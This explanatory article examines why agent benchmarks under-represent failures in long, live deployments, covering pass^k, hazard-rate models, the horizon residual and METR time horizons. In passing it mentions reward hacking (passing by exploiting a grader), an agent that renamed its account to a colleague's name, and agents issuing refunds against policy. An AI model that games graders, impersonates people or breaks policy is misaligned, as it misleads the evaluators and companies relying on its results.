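# Why benchmarks under-represent the failures of long-running AI agents, and what this does to reliability forecasts

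## What agent benchmarks test and what long deployments add

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act in repeated steps using tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can read files, run commands, send messages and change records, and it continues until it reports the job done or hits a limit. Companies use agents to write and repair software, deal with customers and do office work, and some of these jobs take hours or days.

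The usual evidence for how often an agent will do a job correctly is its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to test and compare agents. Most benchmark tasks are short and self-contained, and a script grades the result. Live work often has none of these features, so a forecast that assumes the same success rate in live work can be too low or too high.

### The agent loop in a two-day job

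Suppose a company wants an agent to move its customer database from its own servers to a cloud provider over two days. An engineer writes an instruction to move the data while keeping the shop open. Software passes the instruction and a list of tools to the model, which responds with an action, such as a query that counts the rows in every table. The software runs the query and returns the output, called the observation, which the model uses to choose its next action. This cycle is called the agent loop, and the job repeats it hundreds or thousands of times. A run is one attempt at the job, from the instruction until the loop stops, and a trajectory is the record of the steps in a run.

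The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. It contains the prompts, tools and memory, and it determines how long a command may run, whether a failed call is retried, how much the run may cost and whether the model can delegate work to helper agents. It also manages the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Two days of query output may well exceed that limit, so the scaffold would have to shorten or drop the older part. If that removes a note about which tables are already copied, the model may copy them again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats a test of an agent as a test of the scaffold and model together. The same model in another scaffold is a different agent and may have a different success rate.

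Google Cloud's *Database migration*, a guide for engineers, sets three conditions for a consistent migration: all the data arrives, nothing arrives twice, and changes reach the new database in the order in which they happened. These are fairly easy to meet when nobody is using the database, but for a live one the guide divides the work into phases. The agent first notes the database's clock time and copies everything. Customers keep placing orders during the copy, so the agent then reads the transaction log, the database's ordered record of changes, and applies every change since the noted time. The first copy already includes some of those changes, and the agent has to recognise them to avoid creating duplicates. It then stops all writing to the old database, waits for the last changes to come across, backs up the new database and switches the shop's programs over. It can delete the old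 database only after the switch.

Even then the company may not know whether the job went well. A check at the end of the second day might find nothing wrong, but a program could fail days or weeks later, when it first uses some function of the new database. The company may then have to switch back to the old system.

### The same work as a benchmark task

Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having four parts: a written instruction, a container (an isolated, disposable software environment), tests that check the result, and a reference solution that shows the task can be solved. The agent gets only the instruction and the container.

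A benchmark version of the database job might put two small databases in a container, specify the layout of the new tables, and have a script compare row counts and the results of a few queries. No orders come in and nobody else edits the tables, so nothing in the container changes unless the agent changes it. Each run starts from a clean copy.

Benchmark designers have good reason to start every run from the same state, because differences in score then reflect the agents and some luck, not what happened before the run. Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, with everything the grader checks stated in the description. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an ongoing set of measurements by the nonprofit evaluator METR, uses self-contained, well-specified tasks for a similar reason. Human professionals attempt many of the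 same tasks, and neither they nor the agents should need background knowledge about a particular company. METR acknowledges that this makes its tasks "cleaner" than most paid work.

Some benchmarks come closer to live conditions. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model to play a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight, while the agent follows a written company policy. The researchers wrote each scenario so that only one final state of the database could be correct. A script compares that state with the one the agent leaves behind and checks the agent's replies for any required facts. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by issuing a refund without first asking the customer to confirm.

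### Five meanings of "long"

People call both the migration and some benchmark tasks "long", but they can mean quite different things by it. One common measure is task length, the time a skilled human needs for the task. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time (or 80% of the time). Task length measures how big a job is, but not what makes it long or how much time the agent takes.

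Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, separate five quantities that often rise together:

- The number of necessary actions, meaning the fewest that would complete the task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) uses the term "intrinsic horizon" for this and leaves out whatever steps an agent wastes.
- The number of checkable stages. A stage is a part of the task whose completion someone can verify separately, such as the first full copy of the database.
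- The depth of dependence between stages: the longest chain in which each stage builds on the one before.
- The run duration, in clock time or in steps, that the agent actually spends.
- The amount of history the model sees, that is, how much of the earlier run is still in the text it reads before choosing an action.

An example from Peng and colleagues shows how the second and third differ. Making a hundred independent renames in a body of code involves a hundred stages, but the chain is only one stage deep, so a mistake in one rename leaves the other ninety-nine intact. Another change might start with the layout of a database, then alter the code that stores the data, the interface through which other programs request it, and finally the program customers use. That change has only four stages, but each depends on the one before it, so a mistake in the layout can ruin all of them. METR applies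 similar reasoning to its own measure. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

Some work defines "depth" more strictly. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) counts only the turns that must happen in sequence because the agent can't choose its next commands until it has read the last output. A chain of four stages may therefore be one turn deep, if the agent can write a single script that handles all four. An unforeseeable error message adds a turn. This stricter measure probably better reflects what makes live systems hard, since much of their behaviour is undocumented, but the count depends on how much an agent can fit into one reply.

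An agent's run can be long even when its task requires few actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague over chat where some code was stored, then fetch the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and waited. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but its only effects outside the agent were the new account name and the misdirected message. The run was long because it had gone wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches. If failure is plotted against the number of steps taken, the failures may have caused the long runs rather than the reverse.

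Finally, how much history the model sees depends heavily on the scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points to tasks that require many steps but little reading at each one, because the scaffold keeps summarising or discarding earlier text, at some risk of losing what matters. Other tasks require a lot of reading but few steps. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts tasks with very large inputs in their own category, which would include a single question about a thousand-page contract, even though the model might need only one action to answer it.

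### Capability and reliability

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, since a model's output normally varies between runs. Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. Some also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, but not a company whose agent is changing its only database, because the company may not be able to undo a failed attempt.

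For work that has to go right every time, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that passes 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing three runs out of three. To estimate pass^k from data, an evaluator runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and calculates C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator then averages the results over tasks. Six passes in eight runs is also a 75% pass rate, but the formula gives a pass^3 of 20/56, about 36%. This is lower than 42% because cubing a pass rate from a small sample overstates pass^3 on average.

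Multiplying pass@1 by itself to estimate pass^k works only under certain conditions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) states the main one, that runs of a task are independent. Averaging over tasks causes a separate problem, because agents with the same pass@1 can differ in pass^3. If one agent always passes half of its tasks and always fails the rest, and another passes every task half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass^3 of 50% and the second 12.5%. A company could learn which tasks the first agent can do and assign it only those, but this wouldn't help with the second, which is equally likely to pass or fail any task.

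This is the difference between capability, what an agent can do, and reliability, how dependably it does it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction, measuring capability by average success rate and reliability by success on all repeated runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more broadly. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, it lists four dimensions: consistency across identical runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (whether the damage is limited when the agent fails). A weak agent can do well on all four within a narrow range of work. pass^k measures only part of consistency, and it counts a migration that stops with an error message and one that deletes the customer records as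 the same failure.

### Deployment complexity

Running the benchmark version of the migration five times still doesn't test the agent under the conditions of a live database. Deployment complexity refers to the conditions that live use adds to a test: persistent state, outside changes, other people and agents, unclear goals, and irreversible actions.

Persistent state matters even for a plain retry. If the agent loads a table twice during the night and the run then crashes, the duplicates are still there when somebody restarts it in the morning. The second attempt is harder than the first, and a pass^k measured on clean containers doesn't describe it. A developer who doesn't know that a migration is under way may also add a column to a table on the second morning. In such cases, Google Cloud suggests that engineers consider starting over.

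The goal is also unclear. The agent can't literally "keep the shop open", because the programs can't work while they switch from one database to the other. Somebody has to decide how many minutes of interruption are acceptable, and the agent has to find out who that is or guess. Some of the agent's actions will also have effects that the scaffold can't undo. In the chat example, resetting the agent to an earlier point would have left the account under its false name.

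Deployment complexity does not require a long job. Refunding one customer on a live payment system takes a few minutes but involves real money and a real person. An agent can also work for days in a sealed container and meet almost none of this complexity. It is uncertain how much of it tests could capture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, and it describes systematic tests of agent reliability as limited and unstandardised.

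### Where forecasts go wrong

A benchmark score estimates how often one system succeeds on one set of tasks. A deployment changes the system, because the company has its own tools, permissions and budgets, and it also changes the tasks and the number of runs. At a success rate of 99%, a company that migrates one database will probably be fine, but a company that processes a thousand refunds a day should expect about ten of them to fail. Forecast error is the difference between the reliability predicted from tests and the reliability observed in use. Its three main sources are length, scaffold and deployment complexity.

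The obvious reason for a forecast to be too high is that a longer run has more stages, and so more chances to fail. An early mistake can also spoil later work. But a long run leaves the agent time to notice and repair a mistake, which a short test may not. Peng and colleagues allow for both outcomes in their horizon residual, which compares success in a full run with the success predicted from testing each stage separately.

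It is hard to predict whether a change in the scaffold will make the benchmark score too low or too high. A company may add better search tools, automatic retries and a second model that checks the work, in which case the score was too low. Or it may cut the budget to save money, or use a memory system that drops important details, in which case the score was too high. Anthropic argues that two agents with different computing resources and time limits are in effect taking different tests, and the same holds for one agent before and after deployment.

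The complexity of deployment may mostly make benchmark-based forecasts too high, but some differences between benchmarks and deployment can make them too low. A live agent can sometimes ask a colleague what an instruction meant, and a person may review its work before it takes effect, while the benchmark offers neither. Scoring scripts also reject some good work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem from a successor to τ-bench, as the test was written, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, though an airline might not consider that a success.

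In practice, the three sources occur together. The two-day migration is longer than its benchmark version, runs in a different scaffold and acts on a live system. If it fails after the company expected success based on the benchmark, the company can't tell from the failure alone which of the three caused it.

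## Theory: how success should fall as tasks get longer

### Error compounding

The simplest theory of long tasks treats a task as a chain of n stages. The agent passes each stage with the same probability p, whatever happened at earlier stages, and it can't repair a failed stage. It finishes the task only if it passes every stage, so its chance of success is p^n. Because of this effect, called error compounding, an agent that passes 99% of stages would finish a 10-stage task 90% of the time, a 100-stage task 37% of the time and a 500-stage task less than 1% of the time.

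Because errors compound, a small difference between two agents on a short test can become a large one on a long task. On a five-stage task, an agent that passes 99% of stages would succeed about 95% of the time, and one that passes 99.9% would succeed 99.5% of the time. A benchmark of a hundred such tasks might well not distinguish them. On a 100-stage task, their success rates would be 37% and 90%. If an agent passes each stage with probability p, its success rate falls to one half after log(0.5)/log(p) stages, which is 69 for the first agent and 693 for the second.

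Peng and colleagues use p^n as a null model, which predicts the success rate if extra length only adds chances to fail. A low success rate on a long task is therefore not, by itself, evidence that agents get worse as a run goes on.

### The half-life model

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into equal stages. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a continuous version that uses task length instead. It rests on the hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, given none so far. If the hazard rate is constant, success declines exponentially:

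S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls T50 the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's work. The risk depends only on the total length, so one 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute ones.

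The formula converts a horizon at one success rate into a horizon at any other. Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives t = T50 × ln(s)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore about 0.32 of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about 0.0145 of it. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks. An agent with a half-life at that limit would have an 80% horizon of a little over five hours, a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of under a minute and a half.

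Ord also calculated that if every horizon doubles every seven months, the rate METR reported in 2025, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. A company that needs 99% reliability would be extrapolating very far with the half-life model, so it matters whether the hazard really is constant.

### Tests of the constant hazard

Ord's test was informal. He drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and compared them with METR's fitted logistic curves. The exponential fit about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put it at between a quarter and a sixth. Ord looked at one agent, with a 50% horizon of 59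 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and thought the discrepancy was within the noise.

A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve combined results from people of different ability.

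In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), which allows the hazard to change during a task. λ sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every language model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Because every estimate was below 1, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

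The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a lot at high reliability. Suppose three agents each have a 50% horizon of 16 hours but follow different curves. For METR's logistic curve, the table is based on an assumed 80% horizon of 4 hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
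| Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |

Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with each fitting better for seven language models. According to Ord, the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. He concluded that 99% horizons, which METR doesn't publish, are "deeply uncertain". This uncertainty is a more serious problem for forecasters than the failure of the half-life model itself, because they can't tell from the available data which replacement is right.

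A declining hazard could also come from mixing tasks of different difficulty, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Each task has a constant hazard. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 92% of the time on the easy ones and 25% on the hard ones, which averages 58%. If the hazard were constant over the whole set, average success would drop to 34% at two hours and 12% at four, but in this example it drops only to 45% and 36%. At four hours nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, so the average declines slowly, and a curve fitted to the averages shows a falling hazard even though each task's hazard is constant.

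*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that this problem is general. If a Weibull fit to mixed tasks gives a shape of 0.6, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. The fit rules out only a hazard that falls more steeply than a shape of 0.6 would imply. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for leading language models.

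Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a task of length t has its own constant hazard z. One run succeeds with probability e^(−zt), and two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2zt). A single run has the same chance of success on a task twice as long with the same hazard. So if hazards are constant within tasks, pass^2 on one-hour tasks should equal pass@1 on two-hour tasks, as long as the mix of hazards is the same at both lengths. A higher pass^2 would suggest that the hazard rises during a task, and a lower one would suggest that it falls.

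Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's published runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any agent. The results leaned towards a rising hazard for agents with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. They did so for all five such agents in METR's older data release when Zhao compared runs from different batches, and for three of the five with enough data in the newer release. But in the newer release, this lean disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human testers.

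The apparent rise in hazard may exist only because longer tasks are harder from the start. The test assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked this kind of assumption with chains of arithmetic, in which a language model calculates each number from the previous one, using lists of coefficients in the prompt. The 24-step version was exactly the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. Most of the loss came from the longer lists in the prompt. A second open model, with chains of 48 and 96 steps, lost about twice as many percentage points. Neither model was working as an agent, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if long agent tasks also come with more material to read at the start, they could be harder from the first minute,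 and METR's data would then show a rising hazard even if the hazard did not rise during runs.

It is therefore unclear how the hazard changes within a task, which affects how a company should supervise a long run. If tasks simply differ in difficulty, an agent that gets through the first day without a fatal error probably has an easier task, and its odds for the second day are better than average. But if the company already knows how hard the task is, the second day is safer than the first only if the hazard really falls within the task.

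### Differences between tasks

Other evidence shows directly that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

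*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems and 228 METR tasks. If only task length and the choice of system determined the chance of success, and runs were otherwise independent, all the runs in a set of repeated runs should have succeeded or all should have failed in about 60% of sets. This happened in 83%. The paper also found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, whereas under a constant hazard a 30-minute task would carry 15 times the accumulated risk of a 2-minute one.

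Thinkingbox, a benchmark from Microsoft and several universities, repeats each task more times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its 507 business tasks in retail, travel booking, car insurance, and IT and staff support. In a typical task, a simulated customer asks for a refund on part of an order. The agent has to find the right item, check whether the company's policy allows the refund, ask for any missing confirmation and change only the relevant record. As in τ-bench, a script checks the final database and fails the run if a change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. Each agent attempted every task 20 times, always from the same starting state. The table sorts the tasks by the results of those 20 attempts.

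| Language model | pass@1 | Always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

If all the tasks were identical and the attempts independent, Claude Opus 5 would pass all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of tasks (0.665^20). It actually did so on 241 of the 507 tasks, or 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 attempts on more than three times as many tasks and failed all 20 on nearly five times as many. These counts are more reliable here than the published pass^20 figures, because Li and colleagues calculate pass^20 by raising each task's observed pass rate to the twentieth power. A task with 19 passes then counts as about a third of a success, which raises GPT-5.4's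 pass^20 to 30.6%, although it passed all 20 attempts on only 25.2% of the tasks.

The pattern also appears in coding. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) reports five runs of a coding assistant of the same name on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, using Claude Opus 4.6. The assistant passed 62.2% of all runs. It passed 39 tasks (43.8%) in all five runs and 19 in none. If every run of every task had an independent 62.2% chance of success, it would have passed about 9% of tasks in all five runs.

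### Forecasts for known and new tasks

The 47.5% and 0.03% figures for Claude Opus 5 are both correct, but they apply to different situations. If a company picks one Thinkingbox task at random and gives it to the agent 20 times, the chance that every attempt succeeds is about 47.5%. If it gives the agent 20 different new tasks of the same kind, once each, the chance is about 0.03%, because each new task may be one that the agent can't do. Multiplying pass@1 by itself 20 times therefore gives the right estimate for 20 different tasks, but a far too low one for a single task repeated 20 times.

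For work that repeats, a company should therefore forecast each task separately. Even one trial helps a lot. The counts for Claude Opus 5 imply that an agent that passes a randomly chosen task once will pass it again at least about 89% of the time, while an agent that fails it once will pass the next attempt at most about 23% of the time. These figures assume that every attempt starts from the same clean state, which live systems often can't provide. Passing 20 out of 20 attempts also doesn't establish very high reliability, because an agent with a true success rate of 95% has a 36% chance of passing all 20.

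A benchmark's average score is the right starting point for predicting success on new tasks only if those tasks come from the same mix. Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of attempts at Thinkingbox's retail tasks but 50% at its travel booking tasks. The overall score of 66.5% would overestimate its success for a hotel chain and underestimate it for a shop.

A forecast based on an agent's average success rate per stage is too high when some stages of a task are much harder than others. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent's chance of passing a stage averages 80%. If the chance is 80% at every stage, the agent finishes the task 41% of the time. If it always passes three stages but passes the fourth only 20% of the time, the average is still 80%, but it finishes only 20% of the time. A database migration might have this problem, since most tables may be simple to copy while one switchover step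 is difficult in every migration. Differences between whole tasks have the opposite effect, making the forecast too low when some tasks are easy and others are hard. Both problems can occur in the same set of tasks.

### Recovery and history dependence

The simple formula also assumes that a failed stage ends the task. If the agent instead notices and repairs a fraction r of its failures, its chance of passing each stage rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. When p is 90%, an agent finishes a 20-stage task 12% of the time with no repair, 36% if it repairs half of its failures, and 82% if it repairs nine in ten. A modest improvement in recovery can therefore matter as much as a large reduction in first mistakes. A stage test that stops at the first error would not measure recovery, so the forecast would be too low.

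Agents recover from some mistakes. In an early comparison of failed runs, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes newer language models as much better at adapting to a mistake than older ones, which tended to repeat failed actions. But recovery remains a weak point in Thinkingbox. Li and colleagues attribute 96% of Claude Opus 5's failed runs to a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. This probably overstates the share, because they apply that label first whenever several would fit. An agent also has no reason to look for a mistake if it believes it has finished. In 81% of failed runs across 12 language models, Li and colleagues found that the agent had changed some records and then closed the conversation normally.

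History dependence works against recovery. It means that what the agent did, wrote or changed earlier in the run makes later work harder. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of passing the first stage of a 50-stage task, and its chance drops by 0.1 percentage points at each later stage. It would finish the task about 17% of the time, against 61% if its chance had stayed at 99%. A company that tested every stage from a clean start would measure 99% each time, so its forecast would be much too high. In the migration, a duplicated table might cause no trouble until the agent tries to link other records to it.

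Success may fall as tasks get longer because errors compound, because longer tasks contain harder stages, or because earlier work makes later work harder. The success curve alone can't distinguish these causes, so Peng and colleagues suggest a control for each. An evaluator can measure the effect of compounding by testing the stages separately and multiplying the results. To rule out harder stages, the evaluator can compare short and long tasks whose stages are equally difficult. To test whether earlier work makes later work harder, the evaluator can reset, shorten or repair the history in some runs and compare them with runs that keep it. Peng and colleagues cite two coding benchmarks, ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, on which agents did much worse when they built on their own earlier work than when they started each stage from a correct state.

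Recovery and history dependence can also cancel out. An agent whose success on full tasks matches p^n may be repairing many of its early mistakes while others make later steps more likely to fail. If a company then changes the scaffold so that the agent can't make those repairs, its success rate will fall below p^n.

### The horizon residual

To calculate the horizon residual of Peng and colleagues, the evaluator divides a long task into stages and tests the agent on each one from a checkpoint, a prepared state in which the earlier stages are already complete. If the pass rate at stage i is q_i, the predicted success rate for the whole task is

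P_expected = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

Unlike p^n, this allows the stages to differ in difficulty. The evaluator should calculate it before running the whole task from beginning to end, which gives the observed success rate, P_observed. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

In an example from Peng and colleagues, a coding agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts from a checkpoint. The predicted success rate for the full task is therefore 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the agent completes the full task only 10% of the time, it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted, and the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Error compounding can't explain this gap, because the 41% already includes it.

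Many different faults could produce the figure of 1.41. The first repair may have broken a file that the third one needs, or the record of the run may have grown so long that the agent lost track of its instructions. The predicted success rate may also have been too high. A checkpoint at the third repair shows the agent where that repair begins, whereas in the full run the agent has to work this out. Four separate tests may also allow more total time and more retries than one long run. Grading errors can affect the figure too. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with the automatic grade on 1.4% of runs when the grading tests were written for the purpose, but on 32.4% when the tests came from existing software projects.

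If the evaluator can also check each stage during the full run, the residual splits into one term per stage, ln(q_i / r_i), where r_i is the pass rate at that stage among runs that passed all the earlier ones. If the terms were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the largest drop would be at the third repair, but an edit the agent made during the first repair could still have caused it. To test a particular cause, the evaluator has to intervene, for example by clearing the agent's history between repairs while leaving the code as it is, and then measure both the prediction and the full run again under the new conditions.

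A negative residual means the agent did better in the full run than the short tests predicted. If the agent in the example completed all four repairs 55% of the time, the residual would be about −0.29. The agent might have learned the layout of the code during the first repair and used that knowledge in the later ones, or a failed test at the fourth repair might have revealed an earlier mistake in time to fix it.

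But a negative residual can also come from averaging in the wrong order. Suppose a benchmark contains two tasks of two stages each, and the agent always passes both stages of the first task but has a 50% chance of passing each stage of the second. The correct prediction for its overall success rate is the average of 100% and 25%, or 62.5%. Averaging the stage pass rates across tasks first gives 75% for each stage, and so a prediction of 56%. The agent would then appear to be recovering from mistakes even if it performed exactly as its stage results implied.

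Estimating the residual precisely also takes a lot of data. If the evaluator in the four-repair example ran each stage 50 times and the full task 50 times, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.5 to 2.3 nats by Peng and colleagues' uncertainty formula. The true shortfall could be anywhere from less than twofold to tenfold. Most of this uncertainty comes from having only five successful full runs, and with none the residual would be infinite. The problem is worst for very long tasks, where full runs are expensive and successes are rare.

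Finally, the result depends on how the evaluator divides the task. Two reasonable sets of stages and checkpoints could give residuals with opposite signs for the same agent. Peng and colleagues recommend choosing several divisions in advance and drawing a conclusion only if the sign is the same for all of them. None of the studies they reviewed carried out the whole procedure.

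## Time-horizon studies: why test suites hold few long tasks

Forecasters mostly use METR's time horizons because there are no complete measurements of the horizon residual. METR estimates time horizons from runs of whole tasks, so they already include the effects of any recovery or history dependence within a task. Their weakness is that few of the tasks take people longer than a working day, and METR has timed people on only a handful of those. The estimates are therefore least certain for the strongest agents.

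### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if two people take two and eight hours, the length is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8). Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically collects about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's figure instead.

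METR then tries the new model on a small, separate set of tasks and chooses a scaffold for it. For the main measurement, METR runs every task six times, although it gave eight as the typical number in a March 2026 note. Each run has limits on time and on tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Reviewers check that the agent had enough tokens to finish and look for reward hacking, which means passing by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

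Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Tasks in larger families of similar tasks each get less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is roughly what METR's March 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 imply, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. This is a tenth of the 50% horizon, whereas under the half-life model it would be a third.

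Because both horizons come from one curve, the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. In a METR note on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at the hardest tasks and no worse at any others, because the improvement flattens the fitted curve.

### Common misreadings

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long a human expert would need for a task, though many people take them to mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go that a person would build up gradually. If an engineer would need 12 hours of work to migrate a database, that is a 12-hour task whether the agent finishes in two hours or takes two days, mostly waiting for data to copy.

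The professionals METR times are also outsiders to the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who has to work out how a project fits together before changing it. Somebody who has maintained the same system for years would be faster, so a company that relies on its own staff's time estimates can expect too much of an agent. If staff say a job takes three hours but a newcomer would need eight, the company will look up the agent's success rate for three-hour tasks when it needs the rate for eight-hour tasks.

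A horizon measured on one kind of work also doesn't always hold for another. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. An agent with a five-hour horizon in software would then have a horizon of roughly three to eight minutes for clicking through an office program. Even within software, longer tasks aren't always harder for a model. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from such jobs, although the price should be a fair guide to the hours involved. METR's note leaves this unexplained.

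### The suite runs out of long tasks

When METR published its first horizons in March 2025, the best agents had a 50% horizon of about an hour, which the suite could measure well. It contained 170 tasks, and those that determined the horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Only 14 tasks were longer, and by the end of 2025 this was too few for a precise estimate. METR estimated a horizon of just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate.

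In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take humans eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*). With the new suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell to 2.3 times the estimated time horizon. But METR had times from successful human attempts for only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old suite, and had estimated the times for the other 26. No task was longer than 30 hours.

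*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a blog post by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), gives figures for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. A benchmark is saturated when agents pass so much of it that scores no longer separate stronger agents from weaker ones. The table compares Cotra's estimate with METR's January figures for older models. A correction to METR's fitting method in March lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newer of these models may be a little high.

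| Language model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4.3 |
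| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

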